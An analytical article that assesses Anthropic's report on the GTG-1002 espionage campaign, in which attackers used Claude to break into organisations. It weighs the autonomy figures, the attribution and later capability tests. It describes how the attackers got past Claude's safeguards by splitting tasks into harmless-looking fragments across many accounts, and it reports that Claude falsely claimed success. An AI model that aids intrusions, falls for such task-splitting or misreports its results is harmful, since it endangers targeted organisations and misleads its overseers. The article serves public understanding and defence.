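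The claim about size also depends on whether one counts targets or breaches. The espionage campaign had 30 targets, compared with at least 17 in the August extortion scheme, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of breaches among the 30. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the extortion scheme had "impacted" at least 17 organisations, while Anthropic wrote in its summary only that the attacker "targeted" them. If most of the 17 did lose data, the August case had more victims.

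Later evidence from Anthropic supports its view that the attack was unusual because of how it was organised. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 used 30 catalogued attack techniques, compared with a median of 16, and several low-risk actors used more than 30. Yet GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. The score is Anthropic's own and gives extra weight to agentic tools, so it isn't independent confirmation. It is more informative that only 54 of the 832 actors used AI to move through a network after breaking in, as GTG-1002 did.

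Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the espionage group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. The company published its most notable cases rather than a representative sample. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and several of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step.

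## Was Anthropic's report exaggerated?

Anthropic's announcement quickly set off a political argument on X. Chris Murphy, a Democratic US senator, called for urgent regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to Murphy that people "who want regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Regulatory capture is when a company or industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. According to The Stack, LeCun also accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating away open-source models.

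LeCun's accusation is about motive and doesn't identify a false statement in the report. Security researchers asked more specific questions about how independently Claude had worked, why Anthropic had published no technical evidence, why it blamed China, and whether the attack was anything new.

### What "80 to 90 per cent" measures

The two worked examples in Anthropic's November report allow a rough check of the claim that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

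| | Breaking into a network | Extracting a database |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude's time** | 1–4 hours | 2–6 hours |
| **Operator's time** | 2–10 minutes | 5–20 minutes |
| **Operator's share of the time** | 1–14% | 1–14% |
| **Steps listed for Claude** | 14 | 9 |
| **Steps listed for the operator** | 2 | 2 |
| **Claude's share of the steps** | 88% | 82% |

For the break-in, the lowest estimate of the operator's share of the time assumes a two-minute review of a four-hour run, and the highest assumes a ten-minute review of a one-hour run. If short runs got quick reviews and long runs got slow ones, the operator supplied only 3 to 5 per cent of the time in either example. Measured by time, then, Claude did more than Anthropic claimed. But time can overstate Claude's contribution, because an agent can spend much of an hour waiting for a scan to finish.

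Both examples fall within Anthropic's range of 80 to 90 per cent when steps are counted. This may be a coincidence, since the result depends on how finely each list divides the work. But counting steps is consistent with the written testimony that Logan Graham gave Congress in December 2025. Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities in AI models. His testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), describes the 80 to 90 per cent as a share of the campaign's "tasks". In the rest, people reviewed Claude's output and directed it. When he spoke to the committee, however, Graham described the figure as a share of the work that had previously required humans, which is a different quantity.

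In a preliminary estimate, Graham repeated Klein's comparison with a ten-person team and added that one operator had managed it. Claude would then have filled ten of the eleven roles, or 91 per cent. But this is an estimate of labour saved, and we can't use it to determine who was in control.

Counting decisions instead of labour gives nearly the opposite result, because a person approved both the break-in and the final choice of data. Graham told Congress that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator at various decision points". The percentage is believable as a rough measure of labour, but Anthropic's phrase "without substantial human intervention" is harder to defend, because the operators could have halted an attack at any of the four to six critical decision points.

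### The missing technical evidence

A threat report normally gives other organisations something to look for in their own systems. A security specialist called djnn, who thought Anthropic's paper "smells like bullshit", said these reports usually include web domains, file fingerprints, the addresses behind phishing emails and details of the attackers' tools. Anthropic described the types of tool the group had used but didn't name any of the tools. According to The Stack, a consultant who posts as Kostas T rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

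*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts the report, for which Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, with a recent warning about Chinese state espionage in which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its counterparts abroad published detailed ones.

Anthropic did not answer questions from the news site BleepingComputer about technical evidence, and China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, according to the Japanese site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"). A month later, Graham partly answered the criticism by telling Congress that Anthropic had collected technical indicators and shared them with partners, including other leading AI developers with which it has information-sharing agreements. If so, some outsiders have had material that might contradict Anthropic's account. None appears to have disputed the account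 publicly, but companies rarely comment on threat data they receive in confidence.

Sharing indicators privately makes sense during an investigation, because publishing them would warn the attackers. By November, though, weeks had passed since Anthropic banned the accounts, and the group must have noticed.

In October 2025, the security company Volexity had reported that a group with suspected links to China was using language models in its attacks, and had published indicators of compromise. Volexity had to infer the use of AI, partly from the pace and variety of the attacks and from some "nonsensical decisions", and it warned that no single clue could be conclusive. Anthropic could examine the attackers' use of Claude directly, so it had much better evidence of what the AI had done, but it gave outsiders less to check than Volexity had.

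### Why would Chinese spies use an American model?

The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why, "if China is doing so well in the AI race", its hackers had to use Anthropic. Doing so also exposed them, since Anthropic could not have seen their activity if they had run a model on their own computers.

The attackers probably used Claude because it was better than the alternatives. In internal tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute during 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to ten months behind the leading models. Many of China's best-known models are open-weight. According to Graham, the attackers also tried to reduce their exposure by spreading the work over many accounts, giving each copy of Claude a fragment that looked harmless, and routing their traffic through a network that hid where it came from.

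Graham also gave Congress Anthropic's reasons for blaming China, which its November report had left out. The company had technical evidence from the network that hid the group's traffic. The targets matched known Chinese interests, and the operators worked Chinese business hours, broke for lunch, and took Chinese national holidays off.

The working hours are weak evidence by themselves, because several other places share China's time zone and a careful impostor could keep Chinese hours. The holidays would be stronger evidence, but China had no public holiday between early June and 1 October 2025, and Anthropic dates the attacks it investigated to September. The company must have used the accounts' activity at other times, which Graham did not explain. The network is probably the best evidence, but Anthropic has published nothing about it that outsiders could examine.

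Even proof that the operators were in China would not show that the state had sponsored them. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described a separate case, in which a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, used Claude to attack organisations in China and abroad. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. The case makes it more plausible that Chinese hackers would choose Claude, but it also shows how hard it can be to tell a state operation from a group with looser ties.

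### Familiar techniques, used faster

In a press report in the AI Incident Database, the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Daniel Card, another security professional, similarly complained that most organisations still can't keep their servers up to date or stop staff from choosing bad passwords, and that attackers already defeat them with simple scripts.

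Graham conceded to Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques and had instead applied existing methods at scale. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified at the same hearing, agreed that the methods might not be new but considered the use of AI to coordinate them a critical development.

Coates's argument depends on how slowly defenders work. He cited Verizon research that found organisations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws in their network edge devices, with a median repair time of 32 days. Mass attacks on flaws in CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities can begin in a median of five days. Faster attackers can therefore do more damage without new techniques. Card's complaint also supports this argument, because an agent that tries old tricks on 30 organisations at once will benefit from every bad password.

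The campaign is only modest evidence that operating at scale helps attackers. The group broke into a handful of its roughly 30 targets, and nobody has published an estimate of how many it would have breached without Claude. Anthropic's evidence that AI saved the attackers labour is stronger than its evidence that AI got them into more networks.

### An error about speed

Anthropic made one clear factual mistake. Its blog post gave the attack's peak rate as "thousands of requests per second" until the company corrected it on 14 November. The original figure was at least several hundred times too high, which made the attack sound more dramatic. The corrected rate is weak evidence of the operation's size, because a few agents working in parallel could make five requests per second, enough to reach 3,000 requests in ten minutes.

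Anthropic did not revise its estimate of 80 to 90 per cent, although it cites the pace of the attack as evidence for it. The estimate may not have depended on the wrong number, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing Anthropic's calculation. The mistake suggests careless editing rather than an invented attack, particularly because Anthropic corrected it within a day.

### Who stood to gain?

Anthropic had commercial reasons to publicise the campaign. It sells AI to companies that defend networks, and its report advised security teams to try AI for defence. It had also overstated its models' hacking skill before. In 2024, its security chief, Jason Clinton, claimed in a post that its Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that Opus appeared to have made up both the flaw and the fix in Clinton's example, and Clinton then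 said the post was for "a broad, non-expert audience".

LeCun also had an interest, because Meta had built much of its AI strategy on releasing models for others to download. Neither side's interest determines whether the report is true, since a company that profits from fear of AI attacks can still discover a real one. Anthropic also included facts that weakened its story, such as that Claude falsely claimed success and that most of the intrusions failed.

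LeCun's specific charge does not fit the November report well. In the report, Anthropic did not discuss open-weight models or ask for new laws. The company called for businesses to share information about threats, detect attacks better and strengthen their safeguards.

Anthropic made its requests to government on 17 December 2025, when two subcommittees of the House Committee on Homeland Security questioned Graham and three other witnesses. Graham asked Congress to put government testing of AI models into law and to set up better channels for sharing threat information. In writing, he also argued for "light-touch" transparency rules for the largest developers and for keeping restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He defended the restrictions by arguing that China lacked the chips to train an equivalent model, so Chinese hackers had used an American one, which had allowed Anthropic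 to catch them.

None of these proposals would ban open-weight models. But chip restrictions would hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic and release many of those models, so LeCun had some reason to be suspicious.

The members of Congress mostly treated Anthropic's account as established fact. Andrew Ogles, the Republican who chaired the hearing, thanked the company and later called the campaign an intentional attack to undermine the United States. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, described it as the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country" and asked why President Trump was letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China. Both went further than Anthropic. The company had not identified any American victim, and Graham's written statement referred to "foreign governments and global companies".

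Magaziner also asked what regulation would ensure that AI products had adequate safeguards. The only witness to answer, Google's Royal Hansen, described a voluntary industry framework. Another member, Dale Strong, asked what visibility the Department of Homeland Security and CISA had into such incidents, and Graham said he wasn't familiar with the specifics. The hearing gave Anthropic a prominent platform and produced some useful new detail from Graham, but no confirmation from the government.

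### What the evidence from 2026 can settle

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes attacks that resemble the 2025 campaign, and AI seems to have done more of the work in some of them. In about 34 hours, one attacker, probably an affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations. AI agents did nearly all the work. A French-speaking activist working alone pursued 42 targets and broke into at least 14, which supports Anthropic's earlier warning about attackers with few resources.

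The objection that the attacks were not new is weaker for these later cases. The activist used Claude to develop a way to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The Changsha group set up agents to search for flaws around the clock, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Anthropic still considers the attacks to be of a familiar kind and thinks AI has mainly changed their cost.

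Outsiders can also check more of the September report, because this time Anthropic published indicators of compromise, including internet addresses and web domains. Two months earlier, Microsoft had separately described the method of theft and malware delivery used in one of the cases, a Russian espionage operation. These disclosures make Anthropic's threat reporting somewhat more credible in general, but they don't confirm its claims about GTG-1002 because they concern other attackers.

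The best independent evidence about capability is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network. It has stronger security controls than the earlier test network, and its designers did not plant a way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

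The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them a head start. Another tester, Irregular, also found a large improvement but clear limits. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any at the top level.

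These results counter the doubt that a language model could carry out an intrusion from start to finish, and they support Anthropic's general warning about the speed of progress. In November 2025, the company wrote that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every six months. That month, the AI Security Institute estimated the doubling time at eight months, then cut its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute measures how long human experts need for the tasks that models can complete reliably. Anthropic may have measured something else, but its figure does not look inflated.

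A model's abilities in December 2026 are poor evidence of what Claude did in September 2025. The models are newer, another company made them, and the institute tested them without the safeguards that GTG-1002 had to get around. In the institute's earlier tests, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, in April 2026. If earlier models could not finish that exercise alone, Claude probably could not have run the 2025 attacks without people making important decisions. This fits the detailed account in Anthropic's report better than it fits the company's claim about "substantial human intervention".

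The campaign still has no independent confirmation. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of hacking techniques, has an entry attributing it to a "likely China nexus" group, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's description and adds no evidence from victims or other investigators. The organisations that lost data could confirm the intrusions, and the partners that received the indicators could say whether they found the same attackers elsewhere. None appears to have done so publicly.
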